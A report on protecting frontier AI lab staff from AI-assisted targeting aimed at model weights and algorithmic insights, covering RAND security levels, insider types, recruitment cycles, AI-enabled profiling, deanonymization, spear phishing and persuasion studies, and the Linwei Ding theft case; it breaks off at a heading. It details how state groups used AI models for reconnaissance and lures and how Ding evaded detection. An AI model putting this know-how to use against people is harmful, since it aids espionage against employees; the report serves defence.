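# Protecting AI lab staff from AI-assisted targeting aimed at model weights and secrets

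## What frontier labs must protect, and from whom

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. Its most valuable secrets are the models and the know-how for making them, and some of its staff have access to both. Personnel security covers whom the company trusts with that access, how outsiders might target those people, and how much harm one of them could do. It overlaps with cybersecurity and physical security because an intruder who cannot break into a server may still be able to bribe, trick or threaten someone who logs in to it.

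The staff who need protection are the lab's access holders, meaning anyone whose role lets them reach the models, the know-how or the systems that guard them. They can include both systems administrators and well-known researchers.

### Weights and algorithmic insights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on weights because they are the product of everything the developer spent on computing power, data and research. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Sella Nevo, an author of the report, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo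 on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief running their own copy escapes the developer's monitoring of its customers and can remove the model's built-in refusals with some further training.

Model weights are easier to guard because the files are so large. Frontier models already took up terabytes of storage in 2024, so a security team has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy one. Few jobs require reading the whole file, so staff can mostly work through an interface that returns the model's answers while the weights stay on guarded servers.

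Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building and improving models, have no such natural protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the weights report, uses the term to cover new model designs and training methods, ways of improving a model after its main training, and tricks that make a finished model run faster or answer better. An insight can fill tens of thousands of lines of code or take a few sentences to explain, and its length has little to do with its importance. Experts consulted for the paper thought that an idea as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The same insight usually exists in code, in internal documents and in its inventors' memories, so locking the code repository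 does not stop those people from revealing it.

The value of stolen weights and insights also depends on who holds them. Anyone with modest computing power can use stolen weights at once, while an insight helps its holder build new models, sometimes over several generations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but with the necessary chips, data and engineers, it could have improved every model it trained afterwards. The most likely end users of a stolen insight are therefore other developers and the states behind them, though a thief without those resources can sell it to someone who has them.

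Some insights lose their value within weeks because other people discover them independently, while others stay useful for years. Weights lose value as better models appear, but Nevo worries mainly about a model that someone could use to do terrible harm, and a stolen copy of that model is just as dangerous after a better one is released a few months later.

### Attacker classes and security levels

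The 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is a set of protections meant to defeat that class.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
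| 2. Professional opportunists | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| 4. Standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
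| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

The budget in each class is for a single operation, not for a country. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, so an AI company could easily be among the targets. The assurances for the security levels also get weaker toward the top. RAND says an SL3 system can "likely" stop a class 3 attacker, but says of SL5 only that someone could plausibly claim it stops most top-priority operations.

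Insiders are hard to place on the scale. They share class 3 with criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although an insider has far less money and far more access. A senior researcher acting alone on a grudge belongs in class 3, but one working for a foreign intelligence service gives a class 4 operation an insider's access. This case is harder to defend against, and a lab that has planned only for insiders acting alone has not planned for it.

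The 2026 report keeps the attacker classes and adds a second set of security levels for insights. To reach one of these, a lab first meets the appropriate level for its model weights and then adds further measures. It may choose different levels for the two, for instance SL4 for weights and SL2 for insights, if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a given level would take but do not tell companies which to choose. They also list 44 routes of attack, 38 of them from the weights report. The six new ones include looking over someone's shoulder, the knowledge that former employees take with them, and elicitation, or drawing out secrets in seemingly ordinary conversation.

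### Why the experts worry most about people

Both reports rest on expert judgement because few thefts from AI labs are publicly known. For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government national security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The 2026 study drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten took part remotely in their own time. Participants filled in worksheets rating how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker and how well defences worked. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts and later asked for comments on a draft.

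The workshop participants were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people, such as bribery, extortion, seduction, elicitation, and placing a candidate in a job. This ranking is the authors' account of what participants kept stressing, not the result of scoring human intelligence against the other categories. Three of the 20 participants listed expertise in such attacks, and only one listed AI research. The panel is small, and its members know more about security than about daily life in a research team.

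The experts interviewed in 2024 agreed that insiders were a concern and that people are a serious weakness, but they disagreed widely about how feasible particular human-intelligence attacks were and which attackers could carry them out. The 2026 panel rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, and thought that even amateurs could manage social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access or information.

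Bunn and Sagan found in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The comparison applies to some extent to model weights, which are also kept in a few guarded places. It applies less to insights, which an outsider can sometimes pick up without an insider's help by watching a screen through a window.

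### The recruitment cycle

An intelligence service rarely begins by asking someone to spy. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Burkett divides the work of a case officer, who recruits and runs sources, into six steps.

The officer starts by spotting people who could supply what the service's analysts or political leaders want. At an AI lab, this would mean finding out who works on which team. The officer then assesses whether each person really has the access their job title suggests, and what they want, resent or fear. The target may notice nothing during spotting, but by the assessment stage a friendly new acquaintance may have appeared.

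The officer then develops the relationship, which tends to look like ordinary friendship or professional courtesy. Small favours, such as help with a visa or advice on a minor problem, create a feeling of obligation. The officer moves from acquaintance to confidant and makes a small first request. Burkett's example is an internal telephone directory, which has little value in itself. But people like to see themselves as consistent, so someone who has handed over one nonpublic item finds it easier to justify handing over the next.

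The officer openly proposes the arrangement only in the fourth step, recruitment, and by then a well-prepared target has half agreed to it. Next, the officer trains the source, sets tasks and collects the results. In the last step, the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends contact.

The development stage is the best time for a lab to hear about an approach, because the employee has something odd to report and has done little or nothing wrong. But an insight can already be lost at this stage. To copy weights, a source must agree to do something plainly forbidden or be tricked into it, while a researcher who enjoys talking shop with a well-informed friend may explain a training method long before anyone proposes anything.

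### Kinds of insider

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access who causes harm with it, whether willing, coerced, deceived or careless. Official definitions vary. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*, guidance from a British government security body, limits the term to people who exploit their access or intend to, and treats inadvertent breaches as a related problem. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency, includes both intentional and unintentional threats. NPSA's *Role-Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance*, from CPNI's successor, extends the term to people who previously had access or knowledge. That extension suits AI labs because researchers keep what they have learned when they leave.

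An insider who volunteers can skip the early steps of the recruitment cycle and still end up under a skilled handler. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information for $50,000, intending to do so only once. In Burkett's account, the KGB officer who received him made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and asked how it could protect him without knowing which Soviet officials might expose him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

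Volunteers outnumber recruits in the published figures. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examined 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences from 1990 onwards. Sixty per cent had volunteered. Foreign intelligence services had recruited about a quarter, some 16 people, and family or friends had recruited the rest. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), which draws on a broader set of cases, puts the share recruited or induced by outsiders at 14.0 per cent.

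Neither set describes AI researchers. Both also leave out people who were never caught, and recruits handled well by a competent intelligence service may be over-represented among them. Even so, a lab that watches only for foreign recruitment attempts would probably miss most of the people who decide to betray it.

*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* lists coerced insiders, who act under threat, as the least frequent kind. Burkett writes that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are resentful and do just enough to escape punishment. His reasoning concerns sources who must produce for years. A thief who wants one copy of a model's weights needs an insider to succeed only once, and a frightened person may be enough for that. Some attackers also create the threat themselves by talking a person into a small breach and then presenting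 it as a serious crime. Coercion may therefore be a larger part of the risk at AI labs than its history in espionage suggests.

Deceived insiders believe that they are helping a colleague or having an interesting conversation. They are hard to identify in advance because they have no malicious motive or guilt that could give them away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed, because their field has a culture of open discussion and it is often unclear which techniques are protected and which can be published. Careless insiders can also expose secrets without being deceived, for example by leaving a password in shared code.

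Planted insiders work for the adversary before the lab hires them. A state can spend years training someone and helping them become a strong candidate. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* calls this method costly but highly effective. The adversary doesn't approach them after they are hired, so there is no recruitment attempt for colleagues to notice or for the employee to report.

### The example lab and the two tests of scaling

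Calculations from here on use an invented company, the example lab, which has 5,000 employees. Of these, 500 see sensitive research and 50 can access the model weights.

A security measure scales if it keeps working, at a cost the company can afford, as the number of staff grows and as attempts against them multiply. Some measures can handle only one of these kinds of growth.

The staff test starts from a calculation Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris. Suppose a lab is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 people who can read the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or almost two-thirds. The 98 per cent is assumed, not measured. With 99.9 per cent confidence in each person, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent for the example lab's 50 people with access to weights, 39 per cent for the 500 who see sensitive research, and over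 99 per cent for the full staff of 5,000. Careful selection can therefore protect a small group and still fail a large one. It also takes more time as the group grows. A yearly four-hour interview takes 200 hours for 50 people and 20,000 for all staff.

Even if staff are no easier to deceive, attackers who try more often are more likely to succeed. RAND's feasibility scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the chance that at least one will. Attempts are likely to multiply with AI. *The Digital Case Officer* (SCSP, 2025), a paper on AI in espionage, says that AI can manage hundreds of relationship-building conversations at once, which no human officer could.

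Suppose that each of the 50 people who can reach the weights receives one deceptive approach a month, and that one approach in a thousand works. Over a year, that makes 600 approaches and a 45 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Training that halves the success rate lowers that chance to 26 per cent. If the attacker then sends ten times as many approaches, the chance rises to 95 per cent, so the training is no longer enough even though it works as well as before against each approach. Higher volume does less to defeat a rule that no single person can copy the weights, because fooling one employee is then not enough, however often it happens. More approaches also add to the defender's workload. If each takes an hour to investigate, 600 approaches take up about a third of one employee's year, and 6,000 would occupy three or more people full time.

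## How AI lowers the cost of finding and approaching staff

An intelligence service can only approach people it has found and studied, and until recently that took hours of a skilled person's time for each target. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of this work for a few cents or dollars. The saving is largest in the early steps of the recruitment cycle, when the service finds people, reads about them and writes to them. The saving is smaller, and there is much less evidence for it, once the service tries to get someone to agree to something.

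### Finding who has access

To find a potential source at an AI lab, an attacker has to work out which of several thousand employees can reach the weights or know the latest training methods. Much of this information is public but scattered across author lists, conference programmes, job adverts and career pages. Automated reconnaissance is the use of AI to collect and combine such facts, public or leaked, about many people and rank them as targets. An analyst could always do this for one person, but AI makes it practical for a whole company.

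Google (2025) reported that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were trying to use AI throughout their operations, from reconnaissance and writing lures to stealing data. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Google's Gemini model to look up major cybersecurity and defence companies and map their technical job roles and salaries. Salary data helps an impostor guess who is senior and what job offer would be tempting but believable.

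The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers asked AI models for detailed hierarchies of particular departments at large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources. A lab that sees only its well-known researchers as targets could overlook these departments, but security staff may be able to grant access, and human resources files can show who is unhappy or about to leave. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a target's computer, and asked an AI model to find photographs of the target using it.

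Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models to gather information from public sources and build target lists for phishing (deceptive messages meant to steal logins or install malicious software). The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then combined stolen guest records with data from the guests' devices to decide whom to pursue. An employee who has removed their personal details from the web may therefore still be found through a hotel's records.

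Chinese and North Korean hackers also use AI to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters, as DiMolfetta reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026). The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from asking a chatbot questions to running several AI agents together with little supervision. But in the operations that Anthropic studied, people still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken.

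These cases do not show how common profiling is. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse in cyber operations between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the most common use was making attack tools such as malware, found in 67.3 per cent of the accounts. The sample probably understates profiling, because a request to summarise a researcher's career looks like ordinary recruitment work. AI companies also cannot see what an attacker does with a model run on the attacker's own computer.

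Most of the people and organisations in these reports worked in defence, government, diplomacy or cybersecurity. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state groups it tracks. Judging by how they work, the same methods should work on an AI lab's staff with little change, but Google's and Anthropic's cases do not prove this.

### Linking accounts and building a profile

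After finding a name, the attacker assesses the person's access and motives. A professional profile rarely reveals motives, but an anonymous forum account might, because people complain more freely about managers, debts or visa trouble when they think they can't be identified.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave the summary to the agent, which could search the web. It correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67 per cent), named the wrong person for 25, and declined to guess for nearly all the rest, so about nine in ten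 of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified 25 to 52 per cent, and 72 to 90 per cent of its guesses were right.

These users had linked their anonymous-looking accounts to LinkedIn pages, so they were not trying hard to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that they were easier to identify than most. A more realistic trial used interviews that Anthropic had published in partly redacted form, in which scientists discussed their use of AI. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine and probably named the wrong person for two more. This result is less certain because the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

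To see where the gain came from, the team also built a system with fixed steps. A model extracted telling details from each person's posts, a search compared them with a large set of candidates, and another model reasoned about the closest matches. When the team required 99 per cent of guesses to be right, the search alone linked 4.4 per cent of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile. Adding the reasoning step raised this to 45.1 per cent, while an older method without language models linked 0.1 per cent. Results depended heavily on the material, and for Reddit users who wrote in separate film forums, the full system linked only 2.8 per cent at the same standard.

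An attacker studying a lab would often start with a list of employees and look for their anonymous accounts. Many employees have none, which makes false matches a bigger problem. Suppose that 500 of the example lab's 5,000 staff have such an account, and that the agent does as well as it did on Hacker News, finding 67 per cent of the accounts and making a wrong match for 7 per cent of all staff. It would produce 335 correct matches and 350 false ones, so fewer than half would be right. But even at $4 a person, the search would cost only $20,000, and the attacker could check each match further before acting on it.

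AI makes it easier to collect facts about a person's work. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for each participant and wrote a profile. It found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 per cent. The participants had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to find, but an employee with a public job title reveals about as much.

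Neither team tested whether AI can judge character. A profile can list someone's papers and colleagues correctly without showing whether that person would take money or give in to a threat. Google's analysts saw a Chinese group use AI to compile detailed information on specific individuals, including people in Pakistan. States evidently want such profiles, but there is little public evidence on how well AI can infer a person's motives from them.

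### Writing a credible approach

Spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient, is easier to measure than other approaches because researchers can count clicks on a link. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups of about 25. In the group sent lightly adapted ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked. In the group sent an email written by human experts, 54 per cent clicked. The rate was also 54 per cent in the third group, for which an AI system researched each person, then wrote and sent an individual email without human help. In the fourth group, where a person could correct the AI's work, 56 per cent clicked.

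Researching a target and writing an individual email by hand took the team about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for roughly four cents.

The matching click rates do not prove that the AI was as skilled as the experts. With 25 people in a group, one click changes the rate by four percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The experts also wrote a single invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which suited almost anyone at a university, while the AI researched each person in detail and got no more clicks. Individual research should matter more at a company, where one message is unlikely to interest both an engineer and a lawyer. The models in the test date from 2024 and are far weaker than those now available.

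Because repeating the test on real targets raises ethical problems, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious emails looked to participants. One group rated three AI-written spear-phishing emails, another rated three real ones from an industry collection, and both groups also saw two harmless emails. These ratings can show whether AI-written messages look more suspicious than real attacks. They are weaker evidence of whether people would click, because someone asked to assess an email reads it more carefully than someone clearing an inbox. The small 2024 experiment is still better evidence of behaviour.

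State groups use AI to prepare the story behind a message as well as its wording. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. The Iranian group also used Gemini to translate and to understand unfamiliar phrases. Staff can no longer rely on clumsy grammar to spot phishing.

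Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, describes approaches that look more like traditional recruitment. He says that foreign intelligence officers and their proxies use AI-generated personas and online consulting companies to offer people what looks like legitimate work. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of his remarks, the first tasks may be harmless, such as drafting a research paper or a policy analysis, but the recruiters later ask for classified or proprietary information. The harmless tasks correspond to the small first request in Burkett's recruitment cycle. AI has made such a front easier to create because one person can now invent a plausible company and its staff, and write its correspondence in faultless English. Rozhavsky's warning includes no figures on how many people received or accepted such offers.

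### Keeping many conversations going

After a target replies, someone has to keep the conversation going. Google's analysts use the term "rapport-building phishing" for attacks in which a model holds a believable conversation over several messages before the attacker sends anything harmful. *The Digital Case Officer* estimated that AI could manage hundreds of relationships at once. That estimate doesn't cover how many targets would do what the attacker wanted, a question that experiments on persuasion partly answer.

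*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

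The AI's lead came largely from speed and volume. It answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching. An attacker whose AI poses as a human recruiter or consultant would need the same limits, because instant 300-word replies would give it away. The AI would then probably do about as well as a champion debater. That is still a threat, because an attacker can run as many copies of the AI as they like but would struggle to hire many champion debaters.

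Most of the AI's persuasive effect wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, its effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. Brief persuasion may be enough to get someone to hand over a document, but an intelligence service that wants a source for years has to keep maintaining the relationship.

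Hidden persuasion did much worse in a field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a concrete proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

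The main obstacle was that the covert chatbot often had no chance to bring up basic income. Although the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to prompt talk about economics, 40 per cent of the people who used it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it, since a person has to receive it first. But missed exposure does not explain the whole result, because a passing remark in a chat about household budgets does not persuade many people. On a broader measure of attitudes, the covert chatbot had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Even if all of that came from the 60 per cent whose conversations mentioned basic income, the effect on them was only about 0.06, compared with 0.36 for the open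 conversation.

A sham consultancy doesn't have this shortage of openings, because it can ask about a researcher's work from the first message and pay for the answer. The results from Velez and colleagues therefore mainly cast doubt on slow campaigns to change an employee's loyalties through an innocent-looking assistant. They are less relevant to elicitation, where the attacker doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

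### Faking a voice or a face

An impostor who relies on text may fail when the target suggests a call. Cloned voices and generated video could get the impostor through the call, and could also let them pose as a colleague the target already knows.

There is less evidence on these methods than on text. Google Threat Intelligence Group links suspected voice cloning to Operation Overload, a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that made real journalists appear to say things they had not said. But a recording for a wide audience is easier to fake than a live call, where the impostor has to answer unexpected questions from someone who may know the person being imitated.

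A generated face might help a false remote worker, but Rozhavsky's account of these workers suggests that they still need human help. They often steal a US resident's identity and rely on accomplices in the United States, who supply computers or network access to hide the worker's location. Someone still has to keep a laptop plugged in at an American address. Accomplices cost money and can be arrested, and they limit how many jobs the scheme can hold at once.

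### What an approach costs the attacker

Approaching a staff member is worthwhile for an attacker when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is greater than the cost. Cheaper research lowers that cost, so it becomes worthwhile to target more people, including those with whom success is less likely or less valuable.

Heiding and colleagues applied a fuller version of this rule to criminal phishing. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that about 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a payoff, a rate borrowed from ordinary marketing. At the average US wage, a human expert who writes the emails earns about $31 an hour less than in an ordinary job. The automated system makes about $66 per hour of human time. It costs an estimated $16,120 to build and, at Russian wages, pays for itself after 10,213 targets.

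A break-even point that high would protect a single company, but it depends on the payoff. If a successful attack on a lab employee is worth $10,000 instead of $136, all else equal, the attacker needs only about 130 targets to break even, and the example lab has 5,000. As the researchers point out, the calculation leaves out the work that follows a click, so it overstates how profitable phishing is.

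The next example applies the simple rule to the example lab, using illustrative figures. Each approach has a one in a thousand chance of success, the 50 people who can reach the weights are among the 500 who see sensitive research, and the attacker's only cost is researching the target.

| Group at the example lab | People | Value of one success | Expected gain per person | Worth studying at $1,000 each? | Worth studying at $1 each? |
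|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach weights | 50 | $10 million | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| See sensitive research only | 450 | $500,000 | $500 | No | Yes |
| All other staff | 4,500 | $50,000 | $50 | No | Yes |

If studying one person costs $1,000, only the 50 are worth studying, and the attacker must first find out who they are. If it costs $1, all 5,000 are worth studying, and the attacker can identify the 50 along the way, so keeping their names off the company website gives less protection than it used to.

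The total cost falls from $5 million to $5,000. On RAND's scale of attackers, $5 million is half the budget of a class 4 operation by a leading state-sponsored group. An individual professional hacker, in class 2, could afford $5,000.

A thousandfold fall in cost is somewhat larger than the falls researchers have measured. At the US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, their 34 minutes of manual work cost about $19, nearly 500 times the AI's four cents. Lermen and colleagues paid up to $4 per person for a harder search. Even at $4 each, all 5,000 employees are still worth studying, so the result in the table does not depend on the exact price. It does depend on the value of the least useful employee. If success with one of the other 4,500 were worth only $500, the expected gain would be 50 cents, and an attacker paying $1 a person would not study them.

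### Where the attacker still needs people

The experiments measured clicks, opinions and gifts of up to £1, none of which put the participant's career or liberty at risk, as agreeing to spy would. No public experiment appears to have tested whether an AI persona can take an employee through the later steps of the recruitment cycle, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow one. So far, officials' warnings, scattered cases and expert opinion provide the evidence on how well AI can judge a target's motives, impersonate someone live or run a source over months.

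The objection is strong for long-term recruitment but much weaker for attacks that do not need the target's agreement. A systems administrator who enters a password on a fake login page gives the attacker a way in without choosing to help. A researcher who writes a paid report for a sham consultancy may believe throughout that the client is genuine. The intelligence service behind the consultancy can set tasks by email and pay by invoice, so it does not need to meet its source. Rozhavsky says that virtual recruitment of this sort has largely replaced the methods shown in spy films.

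Easier research also makes little difference to the risk from people who volunteer to spy, because an intelligence service does not have to find them. Volunteers outnumber recruits in Herbig's figures.

Human work adds to the cost of each approach. Suppose, again for illustration, that one person in a hundred responds well enough for an officer to take over, and that each of these relationships costs $20,000 in officer time and travel. This adds an average of $200 for every person approached. The 450 staff who see sensitive research, with an expected gain of $500 each, are still worth approaching, although they were not when research cost $1,000 a person. The other 4,500, with an expected gain of $50 each, are no longer worth trying to recruit, but may still be worth a phishing email.

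In this version, AI increases the number of people worth recruiting from 50 to 500. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being recruited, the probability of at least one success rises from about 5 per cent to 39 per cent. That assumes the service has enough officers to follow up all 500. If it can follow up only five, it still gets at most five relationships, but it can pick the most promising five from 500 candidates instead of 50. How much that helps depends on whether AI can distinguish willing employees from unwilling ones, the part of assessment that nobody has publicly tested.

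## What recent cases show about how staff are reached

Court cases and breach reports provide evidence about real employees that experiments cannot, but that evidence is uneven. Of the eight cases below, only Linwei Ding's theft from Google has gone to a full trial. The accounts of the OpenAI, Palantir and Nvidia cases are still allegations, and the finance cases involve money and customer data rather than AI secrets.

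### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into supercomputers for training large models. According to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered his trial, he began talking to a recruiter in China on the messaging app WeChat in August 2020. From 2021 to early 2022, the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, one of which thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips. A further introduction led to Rongshu, a Beijing start-up whose chairman wanted a chief technology officer. The two men spoke by video in May 2022, and in June the company offered Ding the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

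Ding started taking files in the month of that first call. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The first batch, on 21 May 2022, held 129 files, and after two more monthly rounds he had uploaded nearly 600. Google had software to catch transfers like these, but it relied on details such as a document's authors and the folder it came from, and copying the text removed those details.

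The volume of ordinary activity also made Ding hard to spot. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day, or about 540 million in three months. At that rate, his 600 uploads would have been roughly one in every 900,000 events.

In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman went beyond Ding's general expertise and asked whether he knew Google's internal website. He suggested that Ding tell Rongshu's software group about it, but Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When the chairman asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that it covered documents but not a person's knowledge once they had left the job. The following spring, a venture capital firm turned down the two men's new project, partly because they had not explained the technical details in enough depth. The chairman's suggestion that Ding talk to staff resembles the small first request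 in Burkett's recruitment cycle, but nobody in The Wire China's account of these exchanges is described as an intelligence officer. Prospective employers and investors can have ordinary commercial reasons to want a lab's secrets.

By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups. Prosecutors said that he created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president, who had never met him, to give himself a reference. They also said that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a planned call with MiraclePlus. It is unclear whether the call took place. The voice changer is the closest parallel in the case to the faked voices discussed earlier, but it was meant to fool someone at MiraclePlus, not Google. AI appears in accounts of the theft itself only as the technology described in the stolen documents.

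Google had an early chance to catch Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff wondered whether he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. When an investigator called him at 9 a.m. California time, Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. He denied having or wanting another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case.

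By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages. Investigators found the evidence in Google's own logs a few weeks later, when they had a reason to look further back. Ding had also given his badge to his intern and asked her to swipe it occasionally so that he would appear to be at the office. His laptop's internet address placed him in China, but Google did not compare it with the badge records.

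Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later, someone outside the company told Google about a presentation he had given in Beijing the month before, advertising Google's computing platform to investors. The tip came 19 months after his first upload. Google cut off his access to its internal network within an hour of the tip but did not lock his laptop until the next morning, and in between he deleted thousands of PDF files from it. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

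In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

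How much harm he did is disputed. Prosecutors argued that the documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. An expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could use them to rebuild even parts of Google's system. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the trade secrets to anyone or even opened them after uploading them.

Lawyers also disagreed about how well Google had guarded the documents. In the indictment, summarised in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, prosecutors said that only a subset of employees could see such material. Ding's lawyers told the jury that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also called Google's confidentiality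 labels incoherent. These points mattered legally because a document counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. The jury sided with Google, but a lab that gives everyone access to its research makes theft easier and also harder to prosecute.

Comparing badge records with laptop locations would have exposed Ding's December trip, but he had made most of his uploads by May 2023. Restricting access to the documents more tightly, or blocking uploads to personal accounts, would have worked from the first day.

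### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

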